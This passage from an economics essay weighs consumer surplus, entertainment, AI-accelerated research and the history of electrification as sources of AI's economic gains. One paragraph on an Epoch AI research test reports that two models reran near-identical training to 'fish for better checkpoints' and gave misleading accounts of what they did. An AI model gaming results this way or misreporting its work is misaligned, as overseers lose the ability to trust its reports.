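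There are reasons not to read too much into the ranking. Someone who loses online video still has television, and someone who loses online music still has the radio, but someone who loses every search engine has no obvious replacement. Many people also need email for their jobs. The dollar amounts look too high, since the eight add up to more than $32,000 a year, which is a lot on top of the value of everything else a person buys. People generally demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Church reports in *How much are search engines worth to you?* that the researchers called their estimates relatively coarse, even with about 80,000 participants, and that the online format excluded the 11 per cent of Americans who did not use the internet.

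### What generative AI is worth to its users

Collis and Brynjolfsson have since applied the method to generative AI. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimate that US consumers gained a surplus of $97 billion in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion in US revenue from such tools. In his slides, Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. If both figures are right, consumers received about 93 per cent of the combined surplus and revenue.

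*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, April 2026) reports surveys that asked American adults whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in return for a payment, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The average value users placed on a month's access rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The number of users grew from 98 million to 115 million, so the annual total rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. It had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to the project's website (Nguyen, *What is generative AI worth?*). The increase since March came entirely from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly.

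The average of $124.50 is far above the median, which was only $11.40 in March 2026, up from $3.40 the previous summer. The average is high partly because 12 per cent of users turned down even $500. The calculation treats them as valuing AI at exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the average, or nearly half. The average would have been higher if the researchers had offered more. But these choices were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake.

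These totals cover every use of the tools, including work, so they are not estimates of what AI entertainment is worth. In the March survey, 84 per cent of users looked for information, 55 per cent wanted practical guidance and 54 per cent used AI for writing. Just over a third used it for multimedia. After allowing for other differences between users, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used AI for technical help, information, guidance, self-expression or work tended to value it more. Multimedia use did not have a statistically significant effect.

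The survey also leaves out some of the value of AI entertainment. It measured how much chatbot users would want to be paid to give up chatbots, so it doesn't count the value to people who watch AI-made clips but never use a chatbot. That audience would still have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even if a third of the $183 billion came from entertainment, that would be about $60 billion a year.

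### A dollar an hour

AI-generated entertainment could bring consumers large gains. The United States has about 270 million adults. If each spends three hours a day on screen entertainment, that adds up to about 296 billion hours a year. If AI made each hour worth $1 more to them, consumer surplus would rise by about $300 billion a year. That is close to 1 per cent of GDP, which is used here only to give a sense of scale.

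The gain from entertainment would also exceed the smaller forecasts for everyday uses of AI. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent of GDP is equivalent to about 70 cents per hour of screen time, Arnon's 1.5 per cent by 2035 to $1.60, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 per cent to about $7. These comparisons somewhat favour entertainment because they set consumer surplus against measured output. The forecasts leave out unmeasured benefits of everyday uses, such as free advice about a rash or a tax form.

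Lower prices alone could not make an hour of entertainment worth a dollar more to consumers. Someone who pays $30 a month for streaming and watches for 90 hours pays 33 cents an hour, so making it free would save a third of that dollar. The rest would have to come from greater enjoyment.

If an hour of free time is worth $15, adding a dollar of value to an hour of viewing means making 60 minutes as good as 64 minutes used to be. That seems a small improvement, and anyone who has spent 20 minutes of an evening choosing a film might gain as much from a service that immediately found or made the right one. To match Aghion and Bunel's forecast, however, an hour of viewing would have to become almost 50% better.

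The dollar would also matter more to low-paid workers. For the lowest-paid quarter of workers in Postrel's figures, who earned $530 a week or less, it would be worth about $950 a year for television alone, or at least 3.4 per cent of their pay. For the best-paid quarter, it would be worth about $700, or no more than 1 per cent. Valuing time by wages tends to hide this difference, because it assigns a lower value to poor people's free time.

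### When new content replaces old

The dollar of benefit has to come from improving on what people would otherwise have watched. Non-rivalry helps the case at the start, but it also makes that improvement harder to achieve. Good recordings do not wear out, so each new song competes with decades of old ones that anybody can already play for next to nothing.

The table below shows how much this matters by applying the formula for valuing a new good to AI-made entertainment, again with free time worth $15 an hour. The elasticity of substitution is low if AI offers something quite unlike existing entertainment and high if it offers more of the same.

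| Elasticity of substitution between AI-made and other entertainment | Gain per hour of all screen time if AI-made works take 10% of it | Share of screen time AI-made works need for a gain of $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.67 | 6% |
| 5 | $0.40 | 23% |
| 10 | $0.18 | 44% |

If AI-made works took up a tenth of screen time, they could be worth anywhere from about $50 billion to $490 billion a year to consumers. Audience figures alone won't settle how large the gain is, because it also depends heavily on how good the works are and whether they are good in a new way. A film studio that replaced its effects department with AI and made the same films as before would be at or below the bottom of the table, regardless of the effect on its costs.

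The best reply is that some AI entertainment is new in kind. A character who answers back is not a close substitute for a novel. Making a song about a friend's birthday is a different pastime from listening to one, and most people could not do it before AI. In his review, Cowen wrote that he finds the image generator Midjourney "great fun", as many people do when they make their own songs with AI. The 2026 survey offers a little support, since self-expression was among the uses associated with higher valuations, though multimedia was not. In earlier research on ChatGPT, self-expression covers small talk, personal reflection and role play. But only 22 per cent of users reported it, and much of it is closer to conversation than to film or music.

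If cheap AI works take income away from musicians and film-makers, most of that income goes to audiences through lower prices. But if some creators give up as a result, audiences also lose the works those people would have made.

### Content that leaves people worse off

All these estimates assume that people who choose to spend time on something are better off because it exists, an assumption that may be wrong for some social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested it on TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and set out the results in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

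More than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would want to deactivate each app for four weeks. The researchers then varied what the other participants would do. In one version, the researchers would also ask the other participants at the same university to quit, so the student's network would shrink. In another, all of them would deactivate together, and students could either ask for payment or offer to pay for this to happen. Students had a financial incentive to answer honestly because the researchers told them they might later receive a real offer based on their answers.

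| Average value of four weeks of the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if only they quit | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users, if everyone on campus quits | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, if everyone on campus quits | −$43 | −$9 |

The top row gives the kind of estimate that ordinary choice experiments produce, and it makes both apps look valuable. The third row has the opposite sign. On average, users would have paid $24 to lose access to TikTok if their fellow students lost it too. They kept using it because everyone else did. Among users who would have preferred a world without the app they used, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it.

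Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It is a serious problem for the entertainment case because people can spend a lot of time on a product, and turn down large payments to give it up, even when it doesn't benefit them. The trap also gives companies a bad incentive, since a platform can attract users by making life worse for non-users.

The sample included only students, who may feel more pressure to keep up than older adults do. The results for TikTok are also less consistent than they appear in the table. About 60 per cent of its users put a negative value on it when money was involved, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it.

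Acemoglu has extended the worry to AI, warning in the abstract of his paper that some of the new tasks AI makes possible may have "negative social value". His example is the design of algorithms for online manipulation. In an illustrative calculation based on research into social media, such tasks raise GDP by 2 per cent but lower welfare by 0.72 per cent, so every extra dollar of output leaves people 36 cents worse off. He did not include these effects in his main estimate.

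*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect new harmful tasks to outweigh new useful ones. Cowen replies with the example of Midjourney, which he uses without feeling that he has to because his friends do, and without wishing that it did not exist. The student experiment gives this some support, because the researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5 per cent of students wanted a world without it. A song that someone makes and plays at home has no social side either, so it is more like the maps app than like TikTok.

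But many AI-made clips reach their audience through TikTok and Instagram, where people can already get stuck in feeds that make them worse off. Suppose AI makes two of the three daily hours of screen entertainment worth $1 more each, but fills the third with a feed that people cannot bring themselves to leave and that makes them $2 worse off. The $300 billion gain then falls to zero, even though people watch as much as before.

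## The view that the largest gains will come from a few other industries

The third view is again about measured output. Its supporters, like those who make the case for entertainment, expect most of the gain to come from a few industries, but they have different ones in mind, usually software and scientific research. Economists were arguing about whether growth comes from a few industries or from all of them long before generative AI. The best-known statement of the view that it comes from a few compares growth to mushrooms.

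### Yeast and mushrooms

Economists who used growth accounting expected extra workers and machines to explain most growth in output, but found that they explained far less. In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *A vision of the growth process*, Harberger (1998) called the unexplained part "real cost reduction", another way of describing TFP growth.

*Yeast vs. Mushrooms*, by Napoletano, Roventini and Sapio, reports Harberger's finding that a small number of industries accounted for most of the cost reduction. If growth came mainly from things that all firms share, such as a better-educated workforce or a larger stock of knowledge, it should be even, like a loaf rising with yeast. The growth he found was scattered, like mushrooms. He argued that firms cut costs for many separate reasons, which seldom affect every industry at once.

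The pattern also appears outside the United States and in an earlier period. In *Yeast or mushrooms?*, Prado (2013) found that growth in Swedish manufacturing between 1869 and 1912 was more concentrated in a few industries than spread evenly across them.

Harberger also found that the leading industries of one period were seldom those of the next. This is a problem for anyone who cites him in support of a forecast about AI, because even if gains tend to be concentrated in a few industries, the historical record gives little help in predicting which ones.

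### How to draw a Harberger diagram

A Harberger diagram shows how evenly industries contribute to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). It orders industries from the fastest TFP growth to the slowest (Wirkierman 2014). The horizontal axis shows their cumulative share of the economy's value added, and the vertical axis shows their cumulative contribution to its TFP growth. The curve starts at zero and ends at the TFP growth rate of the whole economy.

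Here is a made-up economy of five industries:

| Industry | Share of economy | TFP growth | Contribution (points) | Horizontal position | Height of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 8% | 0.8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Entertainment | 5% | 6% | 0.3 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Manufacturing | 20% | 2% | 0.4 | 35% | 1.5 |
| Offices and shops | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 75% | 1.7 |
| Construction | 25% | −0.8% | −0.2 | 100% | 1.5 |

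The curve climbs steeply, flattens, peaks at 1.7 per cent and then falls to 1.5 per cent because productivity in construction declined. The first three industries make up 35 per cent of the economy and account for all of its net growth. If every industry had grown by 1.5 per cent, the curve would be a straight line, the pure yeast case. The area between the curve and that line, divided by the whole area under the curve, measures the difference. It is zero for pure yeast and about 46 per cent here.

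The slope of each stretch is the industry's productivity growth, and the rise over that stretch is its contribution. Entertainment's stretch is steep but short. Manufacturing's productivity grew only a third as fast, but its stretch is long enough that it still contributed more. Ranking industries by productivity growth alone would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

The Harberger diagram has two weaknesses. It sorts industries by growth, so its curve will bow upwards even if the differences between industries are only luck or measurement error, and a bow by itself therefore proves little. It also shows the industry where a gain appeared, which may not be the one where it began. If a software firm sells builders a scheduling program for $1 million that saves them $10 million, most of the gain appears under construction. The claim that software and research matter most is usually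 about where gains begin, so it could be true even if the diagram were almost straight.

### Why research might matter most

Three heads of AI companies have given research first place, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett point out in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay from a group that studies trends in AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them were research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI compares AI with the transistor, which spread into every corner of the economy, but even he expects its effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". (R&D is research and development.)

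A discovery such as a better battery or a new drug is non-rival, so it can serve every firm and patient that has a use for it, whereas an office assistant that saves a clerk an hour has to do so again the next day. Research on AI has a further effect that battery research lacks, because if AI helps to build better AI, the improved version can help with the next round and also speed up research in other fields. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025, reports that this loop is the reason many in the field expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did.

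### Faster research at Anthropic

When those interviews took place, the loop was mostly a prediction. The first detailed outside evidence came in November 2026, in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

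METR mainly measured Anthropic's progress with an index that combines models' scores on many tests. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

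Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If the two normally contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the rate of improvement in methods depends on the square root of each, tripling it without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times,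 but settles on roughly ten because the easy discoveries go first. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI caused less than half of that acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. With the paper's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, tripling the pace takes about seven times the labour if computing power stays fixed, but only three times if computing power also triples. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but computing power for experiments is a separate input.

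The index measures how well models do on tests, so even the highest of these figures isn't an economic gain. A faster rise adds nothing to GDP or consumer surplus until people do something useful with the better models.

### A test of whole research projects

AI does worse when it has to do research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. The goal was to beat a method that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and judge the results.

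OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and both gave misleading accounts of what they had done. Two newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, did better but still fell short of the paper's result.

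One project is a small sample, and it required a discovery that a human team had already shown to be possible, unlike the many attempts that led nowhere. Still, the result is easy to reconcile with METR's. At Anthropic, people choose which ideas to pursue and can throw out bad results, while AI takes over more of the work in between. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise lists creativity and judgement among the things AI agents lack. So AI can speed up research a great deal before it can replace researchers, and the case for research as AI's largest gain depends only on that speed-up.

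### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI which fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they deny that research would be the most valuable use of AI.

Their main evidence is that little of past growth came from formal research. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year and TFP by about 0.8 per cent. Privately funded R&D contributed 0.2 of a percentage point, and publicly funded R&D contributed about the same. Together they accounted for half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Extra capital accounted for about half of labour productivity growth, and better management and learning on the job accounted for much of the rest.

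They estimate that 10 per cent more labour would raise US output by about 6 per cent, while 10 per cent more research would raise it by little more than 1 per cent. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. AI companies would therefore earn more by automating ordinary work, especially because the firm that pays for a discovery captures only part of its value.

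The one-fifth figure probably understates research's share of labour productivity growth. Firms buy more machines partly because research has made machines better, and growth accounting attributes the growth from those purchases to capital. In a standard growth model with a labour share of 0.6, research that adds 0.4 of a point to TFP growth eventually adds about 0.67 of a point to labour productivity growth, which is still only about a third of the total.

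Erdil and Barnett also expect widespread automation to come before the full automation of research, because an AI that could do all of a medical scientist's job could also do most other jobs. Of the 14 tasks that make up that job, they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples.

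Erdil and Barnett also argued in their essay that automating AI research would probably not accelerate AI progress dramatically, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. METR's findings count against that, at least for a doubling. But if Tadepalli is right, much of the doubling came from computing power, the input they said would run short.

### The slowest tasks

Jones and Tonetti's weak links offer a more general reason to doubt that any one industry can carry the economy. Suppose a project consists of many steps, all of them necessary, and AI makes some of them ten times as fast:

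| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole project if AI is ten times as fast | Speed if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If half the work still takes as long as before, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall pace. The large gains come late, when few slow steps remain. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

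Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They attribute this to machines having improved at any given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Handing a task to a machine therefore saves money immediately and keeps lowering the task's cost as the machine improves. But the tasks still done by people limit the overall gain.

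The resulting forecasts are cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one from Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 per cent by then. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist. They disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, which nobody can determine from the historical data.

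The idea of weak links also supports the case for diffuse gains less than it first seems to, because relieving the worst bottleneck is worth more than a small improvement everywhere. If that bottleneck is the supply of chips or electricity, most of the gain might depend on a few industries, though perhaps not the ones AI companies have in mind.

### Leading sectors and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has had a similar dispute with historians of great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country's rise depends in the long run on how widely it adopts general-purpose technologies, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund. Many of the historians hold that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, which they call leading sectors, and collecting the profits of being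 first. One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many kinds of manufacturing.

In an interview with EIG (2024), an American think tank, Ding gave electric vehicles as an example of an important technology that is not general-purpose. China may lead the world in making them and still have many other industries that lag behind.

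Ding asks which countries get ahead, and a country can adopt what others invent, so his answer does not settle which uses of AI produce the most value. But his argument weakens the common inference that a technology must matter most in the industry where it is most impressive, whether that inference is made about film studios or AI laboratories.

### What each side predicts for the creative sector

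If AI's largest gains come from research, the creative sector will be a buyer of the resulting technology rather than the main source of the gains. Suppose AI doubled the pace of all research, and growth responded in proportion. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, that would add 0.4 of a percentage point a year to TFP growth, or about 4 per cent over ten years. The creative sector, at 2.4 per cent of US GDP, would have to become about 167 per cent more productive to contribute as much. The research gain would arrive more slowly than this, since a discovery has to be tested, manufactured and sold before it raises output. Films might improve quickly because the models used to make them improve quickly, but how much of that counts as the film industry's own productivity would depend on prices. If a few AI companies can charge studios a lot for video models, much of the gain will be recorded under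 software.

Harberger's mushroom pattern leaves more room for entertainment. Entertainment could well be one of the fastest-improving industries of the next decade, as in the made-up economy above, but it would take up only a short stretch of the curve.

Erdil and Barnett's argument implies that creative work will contribute roughly in proportion to what employers now pay for it. They also expect broad automation to be "diffuse and salient", because people notice when large numbers of ordinary workers lose their jobs. If so, songs and pictures will not remain the most visible use of AI.

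If weak links limit output, the creative sector's share of the economy should fall as its products get cheaper. Cheap images would not make a film quick to produce if actors, rights and marketing took as long as before. Ding's contrast suggests looking for larger gains outside the sector. A country that led the world in AI-made films would be in much the same position as one that leads in electric cars, and it would gain more if its shops, clinics and factories used the same tools.

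## Whether electricity's gains were spread widely

Crowds came to see electric light long before most factories ran on electric power. In *Electrifying America* (1990), the historian David Nye describes world's fairs lit up at night, advertising signs on Broadway, and the amusement parks that streetcar companies built at the ends of their lines to attract more passengers. The Chicago fair of 1893 was famous for its lights, but six years later electric motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machines in American factories.

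People who expect diffuse gains from AI often cite the history of electricity, arguing that electric lights drew the attention but most of the economic benefit came decades later, from motors in ordinary factories. It is hard to dispute that the lights drew attention out of proportion to their effect on measured output, though that measure excludes the consumer surplus of passers-by who enjoyed them for free. The claim about motors is more doubtful, because economic historians disagree about how much of the later growth electricity caused.

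### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

Before electricity, most factories had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. More belts ran up through holes in the floors, and these holes also let fire spread.

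Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

At first, factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

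In the 1890s some factories adopted "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops, and workers could switch off the motors in any idle workshop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power was about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making goods, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

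"Unit drive", with a motor on every machine, eliminated the shafts. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while machines in a group rarely needed full power at once. Owners accepted the expense because they could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer went back and forth across the building. Cranes could use the space where the belts had been, and a factory could add a new wing without stopping production. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

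In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they may overstate the gains. But such gains explain why a manager at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

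Electric drive also saved capital. Without heavy shafts to hold up, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and materials moved through it faster, so the same machines produced more. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital in US manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50 per cent in the ten years to 1929. Output per hour worked rose by 72 per cent over the same decade.

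### Why it took four decades

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the delay famous in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). Economists were then puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David argued that electricity had been just as slow. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of David's argument (*It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*). The large gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first stations opened.

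Devine's figures show how slowly factories changed over:

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

In the 1920s, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points faster per year than in the decade before. David linked about half of that increase to the growth of electric motors.

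The delay came mainly from the fact that the old factories still worked. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), it rarely paid to scrap a usable building and its steam engine, so the full benefits came only when firms built new plants. Power was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated 64 per cent of the power for their motors themselves, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper relative to other prices only after about 1914. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor.

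Factory owners also had to learn how to use electric motors. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free, because switching to electric motors did not raise output by itself. A shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

David did not present 40 years as a general rule. In the abstract of *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), a longer version of the paper, he stresses that the change from one technology to another depends on its particular history.

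David and Wright also found that the speed-up was broad, with TFP growth rising in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. They called this pattern "yeast-like", Harberger's term for growth that is even across industries. They thought electricity was only one of the causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better, whether or not they used electricity.

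### Growth in 38 industries

David and Wright concentrated on manufacturing, which was only about a quarter of the economy. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimated TFP growth from 1899 to 1941 for 38 US industries, including shops, construction and finance, and then calculated each industry's sector contribution. These industries made up nearly 80 per cent of the private economy, whereas the standard earlier source covered about half.

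| Industry | Share of private economy | TFP growth per year | Contribution (percentage points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator entertainment | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.03 |
| Electric utilities | 1.4% | 5.0% | 0.07 |
| Transport equipment | 1.6% | 4.7% | 0.08 |
| Railways | 5.7% | 2.2% | 0.12 |
| Foods | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 14.1% | 1.6% | 0.22 |
| Farming | 10.5% | 0.7% | 0.08 |
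| Whole private economy | 100% | 1.3% | 1.29 |

Spectator entertainment, which includes the cinema, improved faster than any of the other 37 industries, but it contributed only about 2 per cent of total TFP growth. Shops and wholesalers improved less than a third as fast but contributed eight times as much. This is good historical evidence that an entertainment industry can change greatly and still add little to measured productivity.

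The industries that contributed most to TFP growth were often unglamorous, and they changed from one decade to the next. Construction provided about a quarter of all TFP growth between 1899 and 1909, although its productivity fell in the following decade. Food processing contributed the most in the 1920s, with 9 per cent of the total. Between 1929 and 1941 farming provided 11 per cent, second only to wholesale and retail trade. The fastest-improving industry was not the largest contributor in any of the four periods.

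Bakker and colleagues used these results to test the economist Robert Gordon's claim that the rapid growth of the mid-twentieth century was due to four groups of "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and entertainment and communications. The industries in these groups accounted for 38 per cent of TFP growth over the whole period. Their share rose from 29 per cent in the first decade to 45 per cent between 1929 and 1941.

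Bakker and colleagues followed Gordon in grouping wholesale and retail trade with the combustion engine, because lorries and cars made supermarkets possible. But stores also became more productive by getting bigger. If trade is excluded, the great inventions' share falls from 38 to 21 per cent. Electrical equipment and power companies accounted for only 7 per cent.

### How the spillover test works

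That 7 per cent leaves out most of what Devine described, because a furniture factory's gain from its motors counts towards the furniture industry. Economists call such a gain a spillover if it exceeds what the factory paid for its motors and power.

To estimate spillovers, Bakker and colleagues used a method similar to David's. For each of 19 manufacturing industries they took two numbers. One was how much faster TFP grew in the 1920s than between 1899 and 1919. The other was how fast the power of electric motors grew in the 1920s, per hour worked. They then fitted a straight line:

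rise in TFP growth = 2.41 + 0.19 × growth in motor power per hour

The slope of 0.19 means that an industry whose motor power per hour grew 10 percentage points a year faster than another's tended to have a rise in TFP growth that was 1.9 points larger. The intercept, 2.41, is the predicted rise for an industry whose motor power per hour did not grow. From this, Bakker and colleagues estimated that spillovers from electricity added 0.6 of a percentage point a year to manufacturing's TFP growth of 4.7 per cent.

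For the 1930s the same test found no relationship. A broader measure of equipment, which included vehicles as well as electrical machinery, had a weak link with TFP growth in manufacturing and none across the whole economy. Counting the manufacturing spillovers raises the great inventions' share of TFP growth between 1929 and 1941 from 45 to about 55 per cent.

An earlier version of the study, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), gave a separate figure for electricity's effect on manufacturing. The estimates for the 1920s are easy to confuse because each is a share of something different:

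| Study | Share due to electricity | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| David | About half | The rise in manufacturing's TFP growth |
| Bakker and colleagues, 2015 | 28% | Manufacturing's TFP growth |
| Bakker and colleagues, 2017 | 14% | TFP growth in the whole private economy |

Nineteen industries is a very small sample for such a test. Differences in motor growth explain only 22 per cent of the differences in the speed-up. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from about zero to 0.37, so the true spillover could be close to nothing or almost twice the estimate. The estimate may also exaggerate electricity's effect, because industries that were thriving for other reasons built more new factories and put motors in them.

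But the test could also miss a large part of the effect. Anything that electricity did for all industries alike, such as spreading new ideas about factory layout, would show up in the 2.41, not the slope. The test also leaves out gains from workers moving between industries. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, a study of US counties between 1910 and 1940, found that the average expansion of high-voltage lines raised the share of machine operatives in a county's workforce by 3.3 percentage points and cut the share of farmers by 2.1 points.

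Bakker and colleagues call their spillover estimates a "pioneering attempt" and advise caution, but in the abstract of their 2017 paper they flatly reject the idea that spillovers from inventions such as electricity drove growth. That is a stronger claim than data from 19 industries can support. The abstract of the published version (2019) is easier to defend. It omits that claim, keeps the finding that growth was broad, and describes the great inventions as important but less dominant than those of the British industrial revolution.

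### Evidence from individual factories

Comparing individual factories avoids some of these problems. The original census forms for factories of this period no longer exist, so *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) uses reports from North Carolina's labour department. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent.

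Electrified mills had 12 per cent higher total factor productivity (TFP) than other mills, but better-run mills may have bought motors first. Damron therefore compared the change in each mill after it converted with the change in mills that did not convert. TFP rose by about 9 per cent and output per worker by about 10 per cent. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between mills, but not of other changes that coincided with conversion, such as the arrival of a new manager.

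Converted mills had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but the extra equipment explains little of the gain in output per worker, since total factor productivity rose almost as much. The mills also did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron concludes that they must have rearranged their machines, although the reports contain no floor plans to confirm it.

A comparison of full and partial conversion fits that explanation. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more, which could be chance. (This compares different mills, so it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after figures.)

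The records also support David's account of the delay. Larger mills converted sooner than smaller ones, and steam-powered mills sooner than those with cheap water power. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those over 70 kilometres away. After 1915, most new mills used electricity, while many old ones kept their engines.

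Gains of this size are too small to explain the boom of the 1920s, when manufacturing's TFP rose by about 60 per cent. If every factory had converted that decade and gained 9 per cent, that would still have been less than a fifth of the rise. Only about a quarter of factory power capacity switched to electricity in that time.

The calculation probably understates electricity's contribution. Among the factories outside textiles that Damron could follow over time, output per worker rose by about a quarter after conversion. The North Carolina reports also don't record the change from group drive to unit drive, which many factories that already had electricity were making. And a comparison with unconverted mills leaves out anything that helped both. Still, electricity could account for most of the boom only if its effect were much larger than the one Damron found in cotton.

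### Widespread growth without a single cause

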